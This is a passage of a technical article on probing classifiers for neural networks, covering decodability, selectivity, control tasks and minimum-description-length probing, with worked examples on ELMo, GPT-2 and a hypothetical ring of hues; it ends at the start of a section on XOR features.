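# Probing neural networks with human categories: why a decodable label does not show how the model organises information

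## What a probe measures and what its success is taken to show

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network carries at its intermediate stages. A network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called a hidden state. A language model produces a hidden state for every word or word fragment at every layer. Each is often thousands of numbers long, with no labels to show what the numbers represent.

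To probe a network, a researcher chooses a label that people can attach to the inputs, such as a word's part of speech or the colour category of a patch. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records the hidden states at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. Training the probe does not change the network's weights. The researcher then judges the probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of examples outside its training set that it labels correctly. If this accuracy is high, the label is decodable from that layer.

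### The linear probe

The simplest common probe is linear. For a label with K possible values it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W a table of weights with one row for each label value, and b a list of K offsets. Each row produces a score: multiply every number in h by its weight, add up the results, add the offset. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by setting the k-th to exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all j. The probe's answer is the label value with the highest score. Because each score is only a weighted sum, the border between any two answers is flat: a line if h has two numbers, a plane if it has three. A linear probe therefore succeeds when flat borders can keep the labels apart.

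Classifiers of this kind go back at least to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained them on static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts these as perhaps the first probing studies. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a room. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount that over the next three years researchers catalogued many properties they could extract this way, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They wanted a more detailed picture of a network than its score on its main task gives. Training probes also takes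 little compute, since a single run of the network supplies the hidden states for all of them.

### Three claims behind one score

Researchers agree less about what a good score shows. Belinkov lists terms that they have used, mostly without defining them: the "quality" of the hidden states, and the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in them. Some have gone further and treated a good score as evidence of how the network does its job. Researchers have therefore used good scores to support at least three different claims.

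The weakest claim drawn from a probe's success is that the label is decodable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, formally define the linear version of this claim. For a given model, layer, label and distribution of inputs, the layer linearly represents the label if some weights W and bias b can predict it with an expected error within a chosen tolerance. The definition does not involve rival labels or the network's output.

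A stronger claim is that the hidden states are organised by the label, meaning that they are structured along the label's own boundaries and that other ways of dividing the same inputs do not fit as well. Held-out accuracy on one label cannot show this, because the researcher picked the label in advance and tried no others. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) studied three language models doing arithmetic and found that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%) were decodable. But the parts of the hidden state used for one concept mostly overlapped with the parts used for another, more than chance would produce, partly because related concepts are functions of the same digits. When nearly everything can be decoded from shared parts of the hidden state, a good score for one concept is weak evidence of structure specific to that concept.

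The remaining claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that changing it in the hidden state changes the output in the way the category predicts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of how much decoding and use can differ. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the last hidden state is Z itself. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always outputs answer 0. It is therefore right only half the time, even though a probe on the hidden state is always right.

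Something similar happens in trained models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches of both kinds in image networks trained to count objects. A probe could read the count well from some final-layer hidden states, although swapping them for others no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping hidden states did flip predictions, but probes recovered little of the count there. A probing score is therefore unreliable evidence of whether a model uses the information, and researchers who want to establish use need to intervene by editing the hidden state during a run.

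### Harding's criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over when part of a system represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from that debate and proposes a way to test a network for each.

- **Information.** The component's hidden states bear information about the property. The test is a successful probe, one whose held-out loss falls below some threshold.
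- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task. The test is an edit that makes probes for the property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information.
- **Misrepresentation.** The component can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input. The test is an edit that pushes the probes towards the true label. If the output improves, the hidden state had the property wrong.

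Harding illustrates the last with BERT, a language model from Google. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, editing the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability that BERT calls the sentence grammatical. If the probability stays the same, the suspicion was wrong, at least for that component.

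Harding's Information criterion is the claim that a label can be decoded, and Use is the claim that the network uses that information. Misrepresentation extends Use to the network's mistakes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Misrepresentation on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

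Harding gives no separate criterion for the claim about organisation. The closest is the requirement, within Use, that an edit leave other properties unchanged. Harding concedes that two properties may be so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, and that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the hidden states represent. This concession matters a good deal to anyone who wants to say that a network has one particular category and not a similar one.

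### Why decodability is cheap

Information theory explains why so many labels turn out to be decodable. Write H(Z) for the entropy of the label Z, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Z | h) for the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. The mutual information between them is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The network computes the hidden state h from the input X alone, so by the data-processing inequality, I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X). A layer can therefore lose information about the label Z but cannot add any. Anything one can infer about the label from h can also be inferred from X by first running the network.

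Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a network like BERT does not lose any either. There are only countably many sentences, while the space of possible hidden states is continuous, so two different sentences will practically never receive the same ones. (The argument sets aside the finite precision of computer arithmetic.) In that case the mapping from sentences to hidden states is reversible, and the inequality applies a second time, to the step back:

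I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; X recovered from h) = I(Z; X)

The quantities at the two ends are equal, so those between them must be equal too. BERT's hidden states for a sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on what BERT learned in training, so it holds for a network with random weights, as long as that network also gives every sentence its own hidden states.

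Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from a lossless representation. Such a probe can in effect undo the network's encoding and do the labelling itself. Its accuracy then reflects the probe's capacity and the fact that the input determines the label.

If hidden states never contain more information than the input, a probe's score must measure something other than the amount of information. Alain and Bengio found that labels became easier for a simple classifier to extract at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the raw image got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Some of that drop comes from the set-up, because the probe received one pooled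 number per channel, which gave it 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. Still, the error fell at almost every step, even though the information could not increase. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and usefulness with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone in the savannah.

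Even an untrained network can make information easier to access. Alain and Bengio also put probes into a small digit-recognition network before training it, and the random weights alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score the same probe reaches on something simpler than the trained network.

### Should probes be linear?

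A powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, so many researchers use weak probes, usually linear ones. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so whatever made the label easy to read was probably already in the hidden state. Later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so they could at least extract the same information as a linear probe. A more complex probe may construct features that the network never computes. Linear probes are also easy to train, since the optimisation problem is convex and the result does not depend on the starting point.

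Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view. If the aim is to find out how much information h contains about Z, then any probe gives a lower bound. Call the probe's average cross-entropy loss L, that is, the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct label. L is never smaller than H(Z | h), and so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

A better probe has a smaller L and so gives a tighter bound. On this account, one should always use the best probe available, however complex, and there is no reason to worry that a probe has "just learned the task", because learning the task from h is the same as finding the information in h.

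The argument is valid, but it implies that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about BERT, because the quantity being estimated is the same for the hidden states as for the raw sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that the field study ease of extraction instead, which they leave undefined. Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. In theory, BERT's hidden states must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as static word vectors do. With deep probes and real data from eleven languages, the estimate favoured BERT in only five. In the other six the difference was zero or slightly negative. The theory rules out a negative difference, so the probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's hidden states.

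A more practical objection to linear probes is that networks may store information in arrangements that a flat border cannot separate. Lee and colleagues collect examples from the literature: days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in two language models, numbers in spirals, and, in a recurrent network, token positions in concentric shells. No flat border separates an inner shell from an outer one. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that the label is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes this point in a study of test questions that had leaked into training data.

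*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be. Perhaps the most useful suggestion is Harding's, to decide first what the probe is for. A researcher looking for the layers where a property is easiest to extract can use a very restricted probe, whatever the network does with the property afterwards. A probe meant to stand in for how later layers read the hidden state has to resemble those layers, and if they read it nonlinearly, a linear probe will miss some of what they extract. Hewitt and Liang use control tasks, which give each word type a random label, to measure directly how much a probe can memorise.

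These concerns are about how much of the computation the probe itself does. Restricting the probe to linear functions is a reasonable way to address them, but it does not show that the model organises information by the decoded label. An example simple enough to work out by hand illustrates this.

### A ring of hues

An imaginary network's hidden state for a patch of colour is two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the hue's angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, and so on through cyan, blue and magenta. The hidden states form a circle of radius 1. Equal steps in hue are equal steps along the circle, with no gaps or clusters, so by construction the network has no colour categories.

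Now divide the wheel into six bands, each 60° wide and centred on one of the six named hues, and give a linear probe the task of naming the band. Let φ_k be the centre of band k. Set the offsets to zero and let row k of W be c·(cos φ_k, sin φ_k), with c any positive number. The score for band k is then

c·(cos φ_k cos θ + sin φ_k sin θ) = c·cos(θ − φ_k)

A cosine is largest when its angle is smallest, so the highest score goes to the band whose centre is nearest to θ, which is the band θ lies in. For a hue of 50° with c = 1, the scores are 0.64 for red, 0.98 for yellow and 0.34 for green, and the other three are below zero. The probe correctly classifies the hue as yellow, which runs from 30° to 90°. A larger c raises the probability given to the top-scoring band, and at c = 20 the probability of yellow is about 99.9%. Apart from hues exactly on a border, accuracy is 100%.

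Rotating all six borders by any angle α moves the centres to φ_k + α, turns the rows of W with them, and changes the scores to c·cos(θ − φ_k − α). The same argument still applies. With α = 25°, the band that was originally red runs from −5° to 55° and includes the hue of 50°. That band scores 0.91 for this hue and its neighbour scores 0.82, so the probe again labels the hue correctly. With α = 30°, the borders run through the middle of the original bands, at pure red, pure yellow and so on, and accuracy is still 100%.

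A linear probe can decode any division of the wheel into unbroken bands, whether or not they are equal. A straight line through the two ends of a band separates it from the rest of the circle. The band's score is the distance from this line, positive on the band's side and negative on the other, so only the correct band has a positive score. The six familiar colours are just one of the many divisions a probe can decode this way. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) draws the same distinction for a continuous quantity in language models, between the directions along which one can read the quantity out and the way the model encodes it.

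The probe's success shows that neighbouring hues have neighbouring hidden states, in the right order around the wheel. The linear probe would have failed if the researcher had assigned the six labels to many hues at random. A comparison with random labels would therefore seem to confirm the six colour bands, even though the network has no bands. To expose the problem, the researcher needs rival labels that are as orderly as the real ones but have their borders elsewhere.

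Intervening on a hidden state can show that a network uses hue, but this alone does not show whether the hidden states at that layer are grouped into colours. Suppose that later layers use the hue to choose a colour word, and that moving the hidden state from 60° to 120° changes the word from "yellow" to "green". The edit moves the state across a border between the probe's categories, but it also crosses a border in every rotated division, so the change of word does not show that the network uses the probe's categories.

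A second imaginary network does have categories, because it sends every hue in a band to a single point, the band's centre. A linear probe also scores 100% on this network with the original six bands. Rotating the borders by 30° makes each point stand for hues with two different labels. If hues are spread evenly around the wheel, the two labels are equally common at each point, and no probe, linear or not, can exceed 50% accuracy. For a rotation of α degrees, up to 30, the maximum accuracy is 1 − α/60, which gives 75% at 15°. The two networks have the same score on the original bands, and only the rotated borders distinguish them.

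## Parts of speech in ELMo, tested against random labels

ELMo is a language model from 2018 that gives each word in a sentence three vectors, one from each layer. Layer 0 uses only the word's spelling, so a word gets the same vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 are recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions, so their vectors also depend on the surrounding words. Several groups had trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from these layers and found that layer 1 worked slightly better than layer 2.

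Hewitt and Liang suspected that some of this success was due to what the probes themselves learned. Many English words have one usual part of speech. "The", for example, is almost always a determiner. If a probe can identify the word from its hidden state, it can learn each word's usual tag from the training examples and be right most of the time, even if the hidden state contains no other information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on a second task with meaningless labels, which they called a control task, to measure how well the probes could memorise a label for each word.

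### Building the control task

The real task comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text. Its training set has 39,832 sentences, and each word has one of 45 tags, such as NN for a singular noun, NNS for a plural noun and VB for the base form of a verb.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assign each distinct word (word type) one random tag, which they use for every occurrence of that word. They draw the tags according to their frequencies in the real data, so each tag stays about as common as before. In the real task, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". If "run" is assigned the preposition tag in the control task, it is labelled a preposition in both phrases and everywhere else it appears.

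Because the draws are independent, a probe cannot work out one word's control tag from another's. It has to identify the word from the hidden state and recall the tag that went with it in training. For a word that was not in the training data it can only guess. If s is the share of test words that also occur in the training data and c is the accuracy of guessing, the best possible score is

s + (1 − s)·c

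Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

### Selectivity

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with probes that have one or two hidden layers of their own. With one hidden layer, the probe computes

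softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. By default the hidden layer had 1,000 units. An ELMo hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the one with a hidden layer has about 1.07 million.

On ELMo's layer 1, the linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones:

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%:

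97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The extra million weights added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The larger probe can score nearly as high by memorising alone as it did on the real tags, so its 97.3% there is weak evidence about ELMo, though this does not prove that it got that score by memorising. The linear probe has less capacity to memorise, but it still learned most of the random tags.

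Selectivity was much lower for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, which uses random rules, for a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang think the gap between 89.0% and 92.3% suggests that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so they do not conclude that one should always use the simplest probe. A researcher who wants that information may accept a larger probe and then try to limit its capacity.

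Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten larger ones. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the larger probe picks up separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" and combines them itself. If so, some of the distinctions in its output are produced by the probe, and we can learn little about ELMo from them.

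### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang then restricted the probes in several ways to find settings that lowered control accuracy without affecting real accuracy. The table gives their part-of-speech results on layer 1. Dropout switches off a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. A linear probe of rank 10 first reduces the hidden state to 10 weighted sums, then computes all 45 scores from those sums.

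| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
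| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 12.2 on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise random ones. On dependency edges, however, it considerably reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity on both tasks when Hewitt and Liang chose its strength well. On dependency edges, it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points.

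Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective, but on parts of speech it did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers and made some of them worse. Stopping training early also had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity, although it helped with dependency edges. People normally use both methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A small gap does not rule out memorisation here, because most of the test words also occur in the training data with the same random tag, so a probe that has memorised them also does well on the test set.

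All of these probes score between 97.0% and 97.5% on real tags, but their selectivity ranges from 3.4 to 33.0. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on real tags would have no reason to prefer one over another. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Which layer is better?

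Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers. The linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%), in line with earlier studies, but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0). The probe with one hidden layer gave the same reversal, with an accuracy of 97.3% and selectivity of 4.5 on layer 1, and 97.0% and 8.8 on layer 2.

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control accuracy, which is 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2. Layer 2's 5.4-point lead in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower than layer 1's on random tags and 0.6 points lower on real ones. Hewitt and Liang explain this by noting that layer 1 is closer to the input, so it is easier to tell which word produced a hidden state. Probes on layer 1 can then use the word itself as a clue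 to its tag, while probes on layer 2 have to rely more on whatever ELMo has computed about grammar. Results from an untrained network in place of ELMo's recurrent layers fit this account. Its accuracy was 96.3%, almost level with layer 2, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis and leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. That caution seems right, because if a layer made words harder to identify but left their tags just as easy to read, its selectivity would be higher although nothing about parts of speech had changed. They describe the reversal as consistent across probes and tasks, but in their results for dependency edges, the bilinear probe does better on layer 1 in both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

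### Counting bits instead of errors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) look for a measure that would separate real tags from random ones without a search for the right probe. They treat probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short.

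Without predictions, encoding one of K equally likely labels takes log₂ K bits, which for 45 tags is log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits per word. If Alice and Bob share a probe's predictions, encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to that label. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits.

Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, however, and sending it would cost bits too. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block uses the full 5.49 bits per label. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe, from the same random starting point, on the labels they now share, and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pᵢ is the probe trained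 on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

with i running from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data, which is about 950 of the 950,028 training words, and roughly doubled the total with each further block. A probe that does well after few examples gives a short code. Random tags are expensive because nothing predicts the tag of a word that has not yet appeared, so every new word has to be paid for separately. With real tags, what the probe learned from other words helps with a new one.

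They ran this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data with one of the least selective probes, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The next table gives their test accuracies. The bits per label are 5.49 divided by the compression they report relative to the uniform code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Bits per real tag | Bits per random tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
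| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense, because a word's vector at that layer and its random tag never change, while its real tag can change with the sentence. But the code length was still about 1.7 times as long for random tags. Across ten versions of the probe at this layer, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and code length never did. Accuracy could not reliably rank layers 1 and 2 either. With one random seed the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different.

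Voita and Titov also tried a second method, the variational code, which counts the cost of the probe directly. It replaces each of the probe's weights with a probability distribution and minimises

KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution that training produces, and the KL term is the number of bits needed to get from α to β. The expectation is over weights drawn from β. Training this way also removes units that the probe does not need. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random labels. So this method produces a small probe without any tuning, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for one.

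Layer 1 is better than layer 2 for parts of speech when measured by code length, at 0.10 bits per tag against 0.12. Plain accuracy also favours layer 1, but selectivity favours layer 2. Code length and selectivity conflict less than these results suggest, because selectivity subtracts a control score and the code length for real tags does not. Subtracting the code length for real tags from the code length for random labels gives 0.46 bits for layer 1 and 0.65 for layer 2, which favours layer 2, as selectivity does. Code length measures how easily a probe learns the tags from a layer, regardless of how it learns them, while selectivity compares this with how easily the probe could learn arbitrary facts about words.

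### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang write that, by construction, only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that this account must be incomplete. Using a 12-layer version of the language model GPT-2, they compared ordinary probes with a method that adds no classifier. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained 200 vectors, placed before the input as a kind of instruction, so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag.

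This prompting method reached 94.28% on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% on random tags fixed per word. The difference, its selectivity, was 19.80, lower than for a linear probe (40.81) or a probe with hidden layers (24.43). Selectivity therefore ranks prompting worst of the three at keeping its own learning out of the result, but a test on random weights ranks it best. When Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, prompting scored 13.14% on real tags, barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the other two probes scored 38.84% and 47.89%.

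To resolve the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the random network. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed the same, but for prompting it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. The ordinary probes are perhaps better evidence, because they only read the network's hidden states, while the trained vectors in the prompting method also change what happens inside the network. Their control accuracy also fell, from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers. Trained GPT-2 evidently makes words easier to identify than the random network does, and a probe needs to identify words to memorise their tags.

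Hewitt and Liang do not seem to have published a direct reply, but their layer comparison implies much of the point. They attribute the difference in control accuracy between layers 1 and 2 to how easily a probe can identify words in each, which is a property of the layers. Only the probe can learn the control task in the narrower sense that ELMo could not have learned the random tags in advance, so the probe must learn which tag goes with each word. How hard that is to learn depends on the hidden states. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when comparing probes on the same layer. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may come from the category, from word identity, or from both.

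Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of controlling a probe. Their aim is to choose probes that estimate mutual information well, which does not settle how to interpret a control score. In Li and colleagues' experiment, prompting ranked worst of the three methods when the control used random labels and best when it used a random network.

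It is also possible to deal with word identity without random labels. Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which reduce the hidden state to something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word type. The quantity of interest is then the information lost in the reduction, I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)), where c is the control function. *Conditional probing* (2021) estimates something similar by training two probes. One receives only the baseline B, for example the word's identity, with zeros in place of the hidden state, and the other receives both. The result is

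H(Z | B) − H(Z | B, h)

where each term is the uncertainty that remains for a probe of the chosen kind. Because both probes already have the word, neither gains anything from finding it again in the hidden state. This measures what the context adds to the word, which is close to what people usually want to know about ELMo's upper layers.

### What a selective probe may still be doing

The control rules out only one explanation of a good score, that the probe memorised a tag for each word type. This is not enough to support Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the hidden state "genuinely encodes the target property".

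A probe can do much of the classification itself without memorising word types. Suppose a hidden state preserves some of a word's spelling, and the probe learns that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. This rule works for words the probe has never seen, so it raises accuracy on the real task. It doesn't help on the control task, where "quickly" and "slowly" have unrelated tags. The probe would therefore be highly selective even if the network had only preserved the spelling and the probe had inferred the part of speech.

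As with the ring of hues, any labelling that treats similar inputs alike will do better than random labels. The Penn Treebank separates singular from plural nouns, a coarser scheme could merge them, and another could divide nouns into those for people and those for things. All three could be highly selective on the same layer of ELMo, and their selectivity would not show which scheme, if any, matches how ELMo groups words. Hewitt and Liang do not compare such schemes, and their conclusions are mainly about how to design probes.

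Description length has the same limitation. If hues are spread evenly around the ring, the rotated bands would take as many bits on average as the original ones, because rotating the whole ring turns one task into the other.

### Random labels in recent work

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. A control task needs units that recur with the same label in both training and test data, and most sentences, unlike words, do not recur. Several papers from 2026 use a recurring unit other than the word, and others use random labels for a different purpose.

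*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) stays close to the original idea and counts a probe's success only if the probe passes a selectivity test. One of its tasks was to name an object's colour. In a Llama model, a probe with 1,024 hidden units had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but it reached 88.2% on control labels. The probe failed the selectivity test in all six models tested, so the test prevented six false positives. Yet in most of these models, adding a suitable vector to the hidden states made the model perform the colour task. A failed selectivity test therefore does not show that a model lacks the information or cannot use it.

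*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies Hewitt and Liang's method to parts of speech in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout their training. It extends the method to statistics of token sequences, such as how probable a token is after the one before it, using a control that gives each pair or triple of tokens a random value. Memorising helps the control probe for parts of speech, because the training and test data share words. It does not help for sequences, where the training and test data share no pairs or triples, so subtracting the control score corrects for much less. Selectivity is therefore not quite the same measure in the two cases.

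Wang and colleagues also apply the control to the gradients of the training loss, which show how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's next-token predictions. For a probe that uses k directions in a d-dimensional hidden state, they compute π, the share of the squared gradient that lies along those directions. A random set of k directions would get k/d on average, so they calculate log₂(π ÷ (k/d)) for the real probe and subtract the same quantity for the control probe. They call the result Concept Energy. It is positive when the loss is more sensitive to the real probe's directions than to those of the control probe, which memorised random labels. Concept Energy first peaked clearly before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller of two Pythia models and for 9 of 12 in the larger. In the third layer of the larger model, Concept Energy for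 parts of speech peaked once and then settled at a lower level.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had models reason step by step, copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. They then used a probe to predict this outcome from the hidden state. Hidden states from early positions in the text succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by working out the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. One gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang do with words. The other shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between hidden states and labels.

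The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so chance is 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 with real labels, 0.615 with fixed random labels and 0.552 with shuffled ones. Position therefore explains some of the probe's performance, but far from all of it. The weakest result came from Qwen 2.5 7B on a causal judgement task, where the probe scored 0.524 with real labels, slightly below its control with fixed random labels.

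If no item recurs, a probe trained on random labels should score at chance, and the control tests for mistakes in the experiment. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classification and got an average accuracy of 0.332, where chance is 0.333. Probes with the real labels scored between 0.69 and 0.91. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanged whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes stayed at the accuracy achievable from position alone. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual test one random answer letter and reports selectivities above 25 points at the place where the model produces its answer. If each question contributes only one example, its random letter cannot help with any other question, and the selectivity is roughly the probe's accuracy minus chance. *Excess Separability* explicitly uses random labels to detect leaks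 between training and test data, which it infers when a probe beats its baseline on them. To find out whether a probe relies on superficial features, it requires a separate comparison with the best classifier that can be built from the text's surface.

These results are reassuring about the experiments, but they do not measure how much a probe can memorise, because a very large probe would also score at chance if its random test labels were unrelated to its random training labels.

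Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use shuffled labels to check an intervention as well as the probes themselves. They trained probes for five factors in judgements of blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. They then pushed the model's hidden states along the direction each real probe had learned, to test whether its judgements became harsher or milder as psychological theory predicts. Pushing a hidden state hard enough in almost any direction may change the output, so they repeated the edit at equal strength along a random direction and a direction from a shuffled-label probe. For intention and obligation, the real direction beat both controls in all five models at 60% and 80% of the network's depth. The shuffled-label direction is a useful comparison because it comes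 from the same hidden states and fitting procedure as the real one, with only the labels randomised.

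## Arbitrary label combinations in Llama 2 and in networks with shuffled weights

Parts of speech are plausibly useful to a language model, but a probe's success at decoding them is weaker evidence that the model tracks them if a probe does just as well on a label with no evident use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested such labels, each the exclusive-or (XOR) of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

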